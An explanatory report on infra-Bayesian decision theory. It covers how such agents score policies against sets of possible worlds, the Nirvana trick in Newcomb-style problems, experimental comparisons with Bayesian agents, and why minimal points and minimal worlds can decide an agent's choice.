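# Infra-Bayesian agents and minimal worlds: which parts of a large universe decide their choices

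## What infra-Bayesianism is and the problem it was made for

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent should form beliefs and make decisions when the world is too complicated for the agent to describe. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it as part of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. An agent here is anything, such as a person or a program, that receives observations, picks actions and prefers some outcomes to others. Unlike a hypothesis in standard decision theory, which gives a probability to every event, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis may give probabilities to only some events.

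Such hypotheses are useful because every real agent is part of the world it has to reason about. A complete description of the world would include a complete description of the agent, and the agent would have to store all of it in some part of itself. Kosoy gave a second reason in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, and it applies however much memory the agent has: nobody can give an agent a reliable prediction of what it will do, because it may hear the prediction and do the opposite.

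Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) uses "irreflexivity" for the general limit that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis of greater computational complexity than its own. The limit also applies to modeling other agents. If Omega, a powerful predictor in many of the field's thought experiments, has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob cannot have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob himself.

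### The Bayesian agent and what it takes for granted

In the standard theory, a Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses about how the world might be and a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence comes in. As observations arrive, the agent shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted them. It calculates the expected utility of each available policy by multiplying the utility of every possible outcome by its probability under that policy and adding up the results. It then adopts the policy with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that, under some reasonable-looking assumptions, this is the right way to choose.

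How well the agent learns depends on realizability, the further assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses and the prior gives it a probability above zero. When realizability holds, the agent's predictions about what will happen under the policy it follows converge to the truth, by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on the merging of opinions. When it fails, the prior is misspecified and the theorem no longer applies. Guarantees exist for some misspecified priors, but they need strong assumptions of their own, for example that the world settles into a stable statistical pattern. Kosoy objected to that assumption on AXRP, saying that physical systems settle down in this way at thermodynamic equilibrium, after everything interesting has happened.

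An agent can't put every possible world on its list. Gelb points to the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory, which imply that a learner has to start from a narrower set of possibilities.

Realizability is hard to meet even in everyday cases. Suppose a woman can drive to work by the bridge or the tunnel. She might assume that each route is clear on a fixed share of mornings and try to learn the two shares. But the traffic comes from thousands of other drivers, each with a brain about as complicated as hers, and some of them choose their route by guessing where people like her will go. A hypothesis that matched the real process would have to contain all those brains, including the ones that contain a rough model of her. Neither she nor a computer of similar size to the system it was predicting could hold such a hypothesis.

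Her simple model may still serve her well, since a misspecified prior does not always do harm. Gelb illustrates both possibilities with an agent that watches a long series of coin flips and assumes that the coin has a fixed, unknown bias. If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the agent's forecast tends to one half. It misses the pattern, but no other fixed bias would predict better. If the flips instead come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), the agent has seen 21 heads after 31 flips and gives heads a probability of about two thirds. The next 32 flips are all tails. By the end of that run, it gives tails a probability of about two thirds, and the next 64 flips are all heads. The forecast never settles, and each stretch of error is longer than the last.

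Adding doubling runs to the list of hypotheses would let the agent cope with that coin, but any pattern left off the list could still mislead it. Failing to understand one part of the world can also distort the agent's beliefs about other parts. In a second interview, AXRP's episode 14 (2022), Kosoy described an agent that watches a sequence of bits. It has a correct hypothesis about the even-numbered bits but none that fits the odd-numbered ones. The agent can still fail to reach the right beliefs about the even bits, because each hypothesis has to predict the whole sequence, and doing badly on the odd bits can count against a hypothesis that was right about the even ones.

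A reader of Gelb's article doubted that complexity is as serious an obstacle as this suggests, and offered a counterexample. A learner has two hypotheses about a function that assigns a number to any network of points and lines. The first is that the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other. The second is that it is the size of the largest group with no two points joined. No efficient method is known for computing either number in general, but the learner can tell the hypotheses apart with one query, by asking about a network in which every point is joined to every other. So a learner can sometimes identify a process that it could not simulate.

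The answer in the discussion under Gelb's article granted the point and called it mostly immaterial. Outside contrived examples, classes of hypotheses that are feasible to learn rarely contain members that are infeasible to evaluate, and it is very implausible that anyone could write down a learnable class with an exact description of the real universe in it. This is a judgement of plausibility and not a proof. I̶t̶

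### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Perhaps the driver has noticed that the bridge jams on about one rainy morning in three, but has no idea what determines traffic in the tunnel. A Bayesian in her place must still assign a probability to every pattern of tunnel traffic. The driver could instead leave the tunnel under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which an agent assigns no probabilities at all.

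Infra-Bayesianism makes this precise by letting a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. The driver's hypothesis is the set of all distributions on which the bridge jams on a third of rainy mornings. The set includes every possibility for the tunnel. For a single yes-or-no event, such a set can be a range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the series of introductory articles that Gelb's piece opens, uses closed, convex sets, usually called credal sets. A closed set includes its own boundary, and a convex set includes every mixture of any two of its members.

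A hypothesis of this kind amounts to a claim that the world has a certain property, such as "every even-numbered bit is zero." The set for that hypothesis contains every distribution in which the even-numbered bits are certain to be zero. The odd-numbered bits can take any values, including sequences that no computer could calculate. Kosoy said in the first AXRP interview that Bayesian agents hold "a dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple, because they can work only with simple hypotheses and so give those all the probability. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only some property of the world to be simple.

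The agent also has a prior, which assigns ordinary probabilities to several hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that share a property, and the agent learns which properties hold much as a Bayesian learns which distribution is correct. Knightian uncertainty applies only within each set, where the agent follows the maximin rule and judges a policy by its lowest expected utility over the set's members.

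Kosoy told AXRP that any average over the set is again a single distribution, which brings back the Bayesian agent with its old weakness. If the driver treats all tunnel patterns as equally likely, she has made a definite forecast about the tunnel, and it may be badly wrong. If the agent keeps the whole set and the truth lies somewhere inside it, the agent is guaranteed at least the expected utility it calculated for the worst member. How much this guarantees depends on the hypothesis, and a set that leaves nearly everything open may guarantee almost nothing.

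Gelb describes a betting game in which a player can lose money by replacing a set of probability distributions with their average. Omega chooses one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. The player may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline, and wins $1.10 for a correct bet and loses $1 for a wrong one. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and the player's bets.

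Bob, a Bayesian, has one probability distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question, and he assumes that his bet does not affect the truth. Whichever question Omega asks, he must then think that either yes or no is at least 50 per cent likely. He bets on the likelier answer because he expects to gain at least five cents. But the answers he would give to the two questions are both correct only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can ask him a question that he gets wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Bob could avoid this by supposing that his bet does affect the truth, but Gelb considers this an odd causal structure to have to believe in.

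Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a set of all the distributions Bob might have chosen. For any bets she plans, the set includes a distribution in which Omega picks the question that hurts her, so betting has a negative worst case. Declining is worth zero under every distribution, so she declines. The game does suit Ingrid, though. If Omega picked questions at random, she would be passing up five cents a round, unless she had another hypothesis that ruled out the hostile choice and enough evidence for it.

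### World, branch, policy and ontology

This report uses "world", "branch" and "policy" in specific senses. A world is one complete way things could be that a hypothesis allows, with definite probabilities for anything left to chance. At most one world is actual, but a single world can contain several branches, which are histories that exist side by side, as in interpretations of quantum mechanics where every outcome of a measurement occurs. A policy is a plan that specifies what the agent does after every sequence of observations it might receive.

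An ontology is the set of things that a description of the world takes as basic, such as atoms, fields or computations. Two hypotheses can differ in their ontology as well as in their predictions, so values defined in terms of one may be hard to express in terms of the other. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) mentions an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. The agent might predict the world better by describing it in terms of quantum fields, but paperclips don't appear in a list of field values, so it would need a way to express its goal in terms of fields.

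### Where the theory came from

Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Appel, who writes as Diffractor, began publishing the theory in August 2020 in a series of posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Kosoy supplied most of the ideas and theorems, and Appel filled out the proofs and wrote the text. The posts are long and heavily mathematical, and other people soon published explanations. In January 2021, adamShimi's *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* described the framework as groundwork for a theory of learning in the non-realizable case. Kosoy and Appel now send newcomers to Gelb's series instead of their own first posts.

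Sets of probabilities are much older than infra-Bayesianism. Philosophers, statisticians and economists study them under the name of imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* notes the long history of such models and presents them as a way around some difficulties with precise probabilities. Kosoy has openly recognized her debt to this work, though she told AXRP that she had only vaguely heard of the field when she started. She has also acknowledged that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published an equivalent of infra-Bayesianism's rule for updating on evidence, in different mathematical terms.

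The main contribution Kosoy claims as new is the connection with reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards how to act over time. That field had mostly assumed realizability. She also adds a treatment of problems in which someone has predicted the agent's choice and already acted on the prediction. She sees these as another case of non-realizability, because an agent that someone else can predict perfectly cannot also predict the predictor.

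The first version of the theory treated the agent and its environment as separate, with the agent receiving observations from the environment and acting on it. In late 2021 Kosoy and Appel removed this separation in an extension called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy has since renamed Formal Computational Realism. Its agents describe the universe from outside and value the computations that take place in it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later article, summarizes the underlying view that whether something exists is a matter of whether a particular computation happens anywhere in the universe, in any way.

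The 2021 version required that its agents never value an outcome less because more computations took place in it. Under this restriction, a world with nothing left to remove is at least as bad as any larger world that contains it. Infra-Bayesian agents judge a hypothesis by its worst member, so the worst case lies among the smallest worlds that the hypothesis allows. Most branches of a large universe might then have no bearing on what the agent does. The later article offers definitions that drop the restriction, so this result may not hold for every infra-Bayesian agent. This report examines the claim that, under certain conditions, an infra-Bayesian agent's choice depends only on the worlds that contain the least.

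## Scoring a policy against a set of possible worlds

An infra-Bayesian agent gives each policy a single score and adopts the policy with the highest. To calculate the score, it takes its hypotheses one at a time. It works out the policy's expected utility in every world that the hypothesis allows and keeps only the lowest figure. It then multiplies each of these lowest figures by the prior probability of the hypothesis it came from, and adds up the results. In symbols, the score of a policy π is

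V(π) = Σᵢ pᵢ × min { E(u; π, w) : w in Hᵢ }

where Hᵢ is the i-th hypothesis, pᵢ is its prior probability, w is a world in it, and E(u; π, w) is the expected utility of following π in w. With only one hypothesis, this is the plain maximin rule.

The agent takes the minimum over the worlds in a hypothesis, but within each world it averages over chance outcomes as a Bayesian would. If every world gives a policy a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the agent weights the disaster by that probability.

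Suppose the driver choosing between the bridge and the tunnel is planning for a rainy morning. Arriving on time is worth 1 and arriving late is worth 0, so the expected utility of a route is the chance that it is clear. On her first hypothesis, the bridge jams on a third of rainy mornings, and there is no limit on how often or how rarely the tunnel jams. On her second, the city has started sending trucks over the bridge, which now jams half the time, while the tunnel is clear on at least nine mornings in ten. She gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4.

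| Policy | Lowest value, first hypothesis | Lowest value, second hypothesis | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.60 |
| Tunnel | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |

She takes the bridge. If she later gives the second hypothesis a probability above 0.625, the tunnel will score higher and she will switch.

The order of the two operations matters. A Bayesian might spread probability evenly over each gap, so that the tunnel is clear half the time on the first hypothesis and 95 per cent of the time on the second. The tunnel would then score 0.68 and beat the bridge, but 0.30 of that would come from a guess about something the driver knows nothing about. If she instead put all the worlds into one set and took the minimum, she would be too cautious. The bridge would score 1/2 and the tunnel 0, and no amount of evidence for the truck scheme could change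 those scores while the first hypothesis stayed in the set.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent, limited to simple one-step decisions. Their program can combine hypotheses in a "classical mixture", which uses prior weights, or a "Knightian mixture", which is the union of the sets, with no weights. They define the classical mixture as the set of all averages that can be formed by picking one member from each hypothesis and weighting the picks by the prior. Because each pick can be made independently of the others, the lowest value over this set equals the weighted sum of the lowest values for the separate hypotheses. A prior over many hypotheses is therefore equivalent to one large hypothesis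 and gives the same choices.

If every hypothesis contains a single world, taking the minimum has no effect and the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. Aryal and colleagues checked this with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates. In four such problems, their agent behaved identically to a Bayesian agent with the same beliefs.

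### Members made of a measure and a constant

Probability distributions are enough to score a policy before the agent has observed anything. To handle evidence, the theory uses more general members of the set, written as pairs (m, b). The measure m gives each possible history a weight of zero or more, as a probability distribution does, but the weights need not add up to 1. The constant b is also zero or more. The agent calculates a policy's value under such a pair by multiplying the utility of each history by its weight, adding up the products, and then adding b. An ordinary probability distribution is the special case in which the weights add up to 1 and b is zero.

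The constant b is the expected utility from histories the agent's observations have ruled out. Suppose a policy is worth 0.8 if a fair coin lands heads and 0.6 if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 0.7. If the coin lands heads, the agent keeps the heads histories at their original total weight of 0.5 and records the contribution from tails as b = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The policy's value is still 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7.

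If the agent stopped counting value from histories that didn't happen, a world could look like the worst case merely because the observed evidence was unlikely in it. Suppose the evidence had a probability of 50 per cent in one world and 1 per cent in another, and the policy is worth 0.8 in both whatever happens. If the agent kept only the measures, the policy would be worth 0.4 in the first world and 0.008 in the second. Adding the constants, 0.4 and 0.792, which represent the value from the histories that didn't happen, brings both worlds back to 0.8.

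### Converting between utility and loss

Much of the literature measures loss instead of utility, usually on a scale from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. For each policy, the agent finds the highest expected loss within each hypothesis, then picks the policy with the lowest sum of these losses, weighted by the prior. The two versions are equivalent if utility is 1 minus loss. The world with the highest expected loss is then the one with the lowest expected utility, and because the prior weights add up to 1, a policy's total loss is 1 minus its score. The bridge has a loss of 0.40 and the tunnel 0.64, so the driver still takes the bridge.

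Another article in Gelb's series, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, uses the loss form with measures whose weights add up to 1 or less, and interprets any missing weight as the probability of a logical contradiction. Missing weight adds nothing to the loss, so a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome. In the utility form, the same measure becomes a pair (m, b), where b is the missing weight. For example, a measure with total weight 0.9 and an expected loss of 0.2 has a utility of 0.8, of which 0.1 comes from the contradiction. The theory uses this treatment of contradictions to handle agents whose choices someone else can predict.

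### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard example of a choice that someone has predicted and already acted on. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes. A predictor called Omega, which is always right, has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing.

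Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. It recommends two-boxing because the million is already in the box or not, and taking both boxes always yields an extra $1,000. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect given that it has taken that action. It recommends one-boxing because one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there.

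An infra-Bayesian agent can't simulate Omega, so its hypothesis contains both a world in which Omega predicted one-boxing and a world in which Omega predicted two-boxing. With this set alone, the maximin rule wrongly selects two-boxing, because one-boxing could yield nothing and two-boxing yields at least $1,000.

Kosoy and Appel fix this with what they call the Nirvana trick, which gives the agent the highest possible utility whenever its action contradicts the prediction built into a world.

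| Policy | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Worlds with false predictions no longer set the minimum, so one-boxing scores $1,000,000 and two-boxing scores $1,000. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* reaches the same result without an imaginary reward. In its model, an action that contradicts the prediction leads to no next state, and the missing weight has the same effect as Nirvana. One-boxing then has a loss of 0 and two-boxing a loss of 1.

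One critic called the device a shell game, because a modeler who already knows that two of the four cells are impossible could cross them out, and adding an infinite reward only to ignore it contributes nothing to the solution. The critic has a point about this one problem. Pessimism isn't essential to the answer either. An agent that judged policies by their best case and gave contradictions the lowest possible utility would also one-box, as Kosoy has agreed.

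Kosoy's defense is about learning. She thinks reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison than causal or evidential decision theory, which both start with an agent that already knows how its world works. An ordinary reinforcement learner does well in the original Newcomb's problem when it plays repeatedly, but in some other repeated games of this type it never settles on the best policy. An infra-Bayesian learner provably does settle on it, if the game meets a condition that versions with transparent boxes can violate. Appel has added that the Nirvana trick no longer looks like a hack to him. It arises automatically in the most direct translation from a hypothesis that describes the world from outside to one that takes the agent's policy as an input.

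In their experiment, Aryal and colleagues used a predictor that can make mistakes and replaced the million dollars with $10 and the thousand with $1. If the predictor is right with probability α, one-boxing earns 10α dollars on average and two-boxing earns 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. Their agent chose the better policy on each side of that threshold. But the programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The result shows that the program calculates correctly, but it doesn't test Kosoy's claim about learning.

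### Whether this is evidential decision theory in disguise

A reader of an introduction to the theory similarly objected that an evidential decision theorist who was certain that Omega never errs would ignore the same two cells and one-box for the same reason. The reader argued that the Nirvana trick merely hides an ordinary probability assignment in the utilities. According to the reply, the two theories do agree in Newcomb's problem but differ in counterfactual mugging.

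In that problem, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, an evidential decision theorist compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses to pay, as does a causal decision theorist.

The infra-Bayesian agent scores whole policies, including what they do after tails. When the prediction is correct, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If the predictor wrongly expects a paying agent to refuse, tails yields nothing and heads leads to a contradiction. Even if the agent values a contradiction only as highly as the $10,000 prize, this world is worth $5,000, so the correct prediction is still the worst case for paying.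 If the predictor wrongly expects a refusing agent to pay, the agent gets the prize after tails and a contradiction after heads, so this isn't the worst case for refusing. Paying therefore scores $4,950 and refusing scores zero, so the agent pays.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* also analyses XOR blackmail, a problem in which the theories recommend different choices. A house has a 1 per cent chance of a termite infestation that would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the owner, sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because payment is evidence that the house has no termites. But an owner with a policy of paying gets the letter in the 99 per cent of cases without termites,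 and loses $10,990 on average. An owner with a policy of refusing loses $10,000 on average, and the infra-Bayesian agent chooses this policy.

So the theory differs from evidential decision theory, although both recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem. It is closer to updateless decision theory, under which an agent also chooses its policy as if it had not yet observed anything, and also pays in counterfactual mugging. Gelb's article compares it to functional decision theory, a related theory, and describes the infra-Bayesian version as an approximation whose advantage is that it can run as code in an agent that learns from its environment.

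### Predictions about situations that never arise

The Nirvana trick fails when the agent never gets a chance to prove a prediction wrong. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the second one if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box on seeing it full. The best policies take only the second box when it is full and earn $1,000,000.

One policy is to take only the second box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. The hypothesis includes a world in which Omega predicted that the agent would take both boxes on seeing a full one. In that world the second box is empty, so the agent takes both and gets $1,000. Omega's prediction was false, but it was about a full box that the agent never saw, so no action contradicts it and there is no Nirvana. The policy's lowest value is therefore $1,000. A policy of always taking both boxes has the same lowest value.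 Under either policy the agent learns to expect an empty box, and it has no reason to prefer the first, which would in fact have earned it $1 million.

Kosoy and Appel call the missing condition pseudocausality. Roughly, a problem satisfies it if every inferior policy differs from the best policy in some situation that can occur under the inferior policy. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* states a theorem that, for problems that meet this condition, the best result in the infra-Bayesian model approaches the best result in the original problem as the agent gives more and more weight to the long run. Newcomb's original problem, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail meet the condition.

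Occasional mistakes by Omega can restore the right answer. Suppose Omega has a small probability of filling the box by accident even when it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it full. An agent that would in fact one-box then has a chance to contradict the prediction. If Nirvana is infinitely good, any such chance is enough to rule out the false prediction. If Nirvana is only as good as the best ordinary outcome, ruling it out may take many rounds. With a 1 per cent accident rate, the chance of 500 rounds without an accident is below 1 per cent, so a world in which Omega keeps making the false prediction will almost certainly reach a contradiction by then. In the long run the agent does best to one-box when the box is full.

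Kosoy leans towards thinking we shouldn't expect agents of this kind to solve the version without mistakes. To learn anything, an agent that sees something its hypothesis ruled out has to drop the hypothesis, and it can't then keep following the policy that the hypothesis recommended. The critic of the Nirvana trick answered that he expected a learning agent to solve such problems despite this difficulty. Kosoy suspected that this could be proved impossible, but she didn't give a proof in that exchange. She also noted that pseudocausality is not quite the right test of which problems are fair to physicalist agents, and that such agents would one-box in a straightforward repeated version of this problem.

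### Strokes, meteors and the price of pessimism

Other critics think judging by the worst case is itself a mistake. One pointed out that in the worst case he would have a stroke in the next few seconds and die, but he doesn't choose his plans by how well they do in that case. An agent that chose plans this way might never get anything done.

Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what it doesn't know and can't learn. For example, one of the hypotheses in its prior can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly.

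Appel compared two coins to show what makes a hypothesis learnable. In one hypothesis, an adversary picks a coin of any bias at the start, and the agent has to predict the flips. In the other, the adversary can change the bias before every flip. A policy of betting according to the results so far does well in the long run against any fixed coin, so even its worst case is good. No policy does well against the changing coin, because past flips reveal nothing about the next one. Because the agent applies the minimum to whole policies, a policy's score includes the benefit of what the agent would learn while following it.

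A hypothesis in which the agent is doomed whatever it does has no effect on its choice. Suppose the driver assigns 5 per cent of her prior to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including a meteor destroying the city. Both routes have a lowest value of 0 under that hypothesis. Her other hypotheses keep their relative weights, so the scores fall from 0.60 and 0.36 to 0.57 and 0.342, and she still takes the bridge. A hypothesis that guaranteed the best possible outcome on either route wouldn't affect her choice either, because it would also give every policy the same value.

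Meteors don't quite make every policy equal, though. As another reader objected, someone about to die could still spend the time on pleasure or tearful goodbyes. Appel replied by distinguishing Knightian uncertainty about the meteor from a meteor that is merely improbable. Suppose a day of work is worth 1 without a meteor and 0 with one, while a day of goodbyes is worth 0.7 without a meteor and 0.1 with one. If a single hypothesis leaves completely open whether a meteor will hit, the lowest value is 0 for work and 0.1 for goodbyes, so the agent chooses goodbyes. Appel accepted that it will do the same tomorrow if nothing ever narrows the hypothesis. If the agent instead gives 95 per cent to a hypothesis without a meteor and 5 per cent to one with a meteor, work scores 0.95 and goodbyes 0.67, so it works. It would still take precautions against regret that take very little effort, such as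 a quick call to its parents.

A harder case is a hypothesis in which some drastic action would limit the damage. One reader imagined a hostile superintelligence that needs energy to do harm, and worried that the agent would burn all the energy it could to keep it from the enemy. Appel calculated that the agent acts normally if the probability that things are normal, multiplied by the loss from burning the energy, exceeds the probability of the hostile hypothesis, multiplied by the loss that burning the energy would prevent. This is an ordinary comparison of stakes and gives sensible results for sensible numbers. But an improbable hostile hypothesis can still determine the agent's choice if the difference between its outcomes is large enough, as it can for a Bayesian, so the reply offers no special protection against far-fetched threats.

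Both Kosoy's and Appel's replies depend on how the designer divides the agent's uncertainty between the prior and the sets. Aryal and colleagues gave one of their agents a bandit problem with two arms, in which an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets the payout rates at every step. The first arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4, and would keep doing so even if the first arm paid better a thousand times in a row. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct because a hostile mechanism could be luring the agent. If the mechanism is harmless and the first arm is better, the agent will never find out. The infra-Bayesian agent had a better worst case than the Bayesian agents in the comparison, but each of those was certain of one extreme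 combination of payout rates. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with an even spread over the permitted rates would also have chosen the second arm.

A further experiment directly measured how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. One arm gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, but not "safe" ones, the better arm also has some chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better and Knightian uncertainty for whether the world was safe. The researchers measured each agent's regret, which is its shortfall compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

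| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The Bayesian agents in the table always pulled the arm with the higher expected value. When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with an accurate prior and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the accurate Bayesian. Appel's distinction suggests treating the risky world as an improbable hypothesis instead of leaving it open. This would recover most of the reward lost in safe worlds, but the agent would then depend on someone having chosen the right probability.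 If it expected 1 per cent of worlds to be risky when the true figure was 99 per cent, its regret would be about 610, the same as that of the Bayesian with the badly wrong prior.

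## Finding the worlds that decide the choice

A hypothesis may allow infinitely many worlds, but the agent can usually score a policy without calculating its expected utility in most of them. It can leave out mixtures of other worlds, and any world that is never worse than some other allowed world. If the agent's values meet a certain condition, it can also leave out any world that contains a smaller allowed world. Leaving these worlds out doesn't change any policy's score.

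The example used throughout is invented and doesn't model any real physics. A universe has a branch A and may also have a branch B. The agent's policy affects both branches, and a world's utility is the sum of the values in its branches. Policy 1 yields 5 in A and 100 in B. Policy 2 yields 6 in A and 0 in B. The agent has a single hypothesis, which leaves the existence of B completely open.

| World | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
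|---|---|---|
| A only | 5 | 6 |
| A and B | 105 | 6 |
| Lowest value | 5 | 6 |

The agent adopts policy 2 because it earns one more unit in A, although policy 1 would earn 99 more if B exists. A Bayesian would have to give B some probability q, which makes policy 1 worth 5 + 100q, and would prefer policy 1 once q is above 0.01.

### Leaving out mixtures

The table lists two worlds, but the hypothesis allows many more. Worlds can be probabilistic, so for every probability from 0 to 1, there is a world in which B exists with that probability. Each of these worlds is a mixture of the two in the table. Policy 1 is worth 35 in the world where B exists with probability 0.3, and at least 5 in every mixture.

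Under any policy, the expected utility of a mixture is a weighted average of the expected utilities of its ingredients, so at least one ingredient is as bad as the mixture or worse. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), uses this fact to justify working with closed, convex sets. Adding the mixtures and the boundary to a set doesn't change the minimum for any decision, so a theorist may as well include them from the start. Someone who has to calculate the minimum can instead keep only the corners.

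*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) points out that finding the lowest expected utility is a linear program when there are finitely many possible states and the hypothesis consists of finitely many limits on expected values. A linear program minimises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, and for a set of probability distributions it always has a solution at a corner of the set. The paper treats complete ignorance as the set of all distributions. Each corner of that set makes one state certain, so a completely ignorant agent scores each policy by its worst outcome.

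The positions of the corners depend on what the hypothesis rules out. Suppose it limits the probability of B to between 0.02 and 0.3. Policy 1 is now worth at least 7 and beats policy 2. The upper limit of 0.3 doesn't affect either score.

A hypothesis that requires only that B have some probability above zero helps policy 1 much less. Policy 1 is worth more than 5 in every world the hypothesis allows, but its value can be arbitrarily close to 5, so no world in the set has the lowest value. Closing the set adds the world in which B has a probability of zero, where policy 1 reaches its minimum of 5. The agent chooses policy 2 whether or not the set is closed. To change that choice, a hypothesis has to set a lower bound above 0.01 on the probability of B.

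### Leaving out members that are never worse

Once the agent has seen evidence, its hypothesis consists of pairs (m, b) of a measure and a constant, which allow another saving.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent faces its choice. On heads, it chooses between the two policies as before, and on tails it receives a fixed payoff that it knows only to be between 2 and 4. When the coin lands heads, the agent keeps the heads histories at half their original weight and records half the tails payoff as b, which is therefore between 1 and 2.

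The probability of B now varies across the set from 0 to 1, and the constant b varies from 1 to 2, so the set is like a rectangle. For any probability of B, the member with b = 2 is worth one unit more than the member with b = 1, whichever policy the agent follows. The agent can therefore discard every member with b above 1, which leaves one side of the rectangle. It can then discard the mixtures, which leaves the two ends of that side. Policy 1 scores 0.5 × 5 + 1 = 3.5 and policy 2 scores 0.5 × 6 + 1 = 4. Subtracting the constant and doubling the result gives back the original 5 and 6.

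The theory expresses this saving as an order on the members of the set. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, one pair lies above another if the agent can turn the lower pair into the higher one by the following changes:

- adding weight to some histories;
- raising the constant;
- taking weight away from some histories and raising the constant by at least as much.

None of these changes can lower a policy's value. Extra weight can't do harm, because no history has negative utility. Taking away a weight of 0.2 costs at most 0.2, because no history has a utility above 1, and the increase in the constant makes up for it. In symbols, (m′, b′) lies above (m, b) if

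(m′, b′) = (m, b) + (m\*, b\*)

where b\* is at least as large as the total weight that m\* takes away, and the two pairs are different. A minimal point is a member of the set that lies above no other member. The reverse operation, adding every pair that lies above some existing member, is called upper completion.

Appel proved in 2020 that every member of a closed set either is a minimal point or lies above one. The minimal points are therefore enough to compute every policy's score. He also showed that if adding a pair to a closed, convex set would leave the minimum unchanged for every possible utility function, then the pair is already in the set or lies above something in it.

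Aryal and colleagues' program depends on both savings. It stores only the minimal points that aren't mixtures of other minimal points, much as a drawing program stores a polygon as a list of corners. New evidence doesn't make the list longer, because the basic update is linear. It turns straight lines into straight lines, so it creates no new corners and the program only has to update the ones it has.

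Discarding pairs in this way can't remove the world that contains both A and B. If two probability distributions differ, neither lies above the other. Both have a total weight of 1 and a constant of zero, so turning one into the other takes weight away from some history without raising the constant. Every member of a hypothesis made only of probability distributions is therefore a minimal point.

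This is correct because the order has to hold for every utility function. A utility function could give 1 to a universe with A alone and 0 to a universe with both branches, which would make the larger world worse. The agent can leave out the larger world only by using its own utility function.

### Leaving out larger worlds

One world contains another if it has everything in the other world, unchanged, and possibly more. A world in a hypothesis is a minimal world if removing anything from it gives a world outside the hypothesis. In the example, the world with just A is the only minimal world, although both worlds in the table are minimal points.

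Whether a world is minimal depends on the hypothesis. If the hypothesis guarantees B, it rules out a world with only A, so the minimal world is the one with both branches. In that world, policy 1 scores 105 and policy 2 scores 6.

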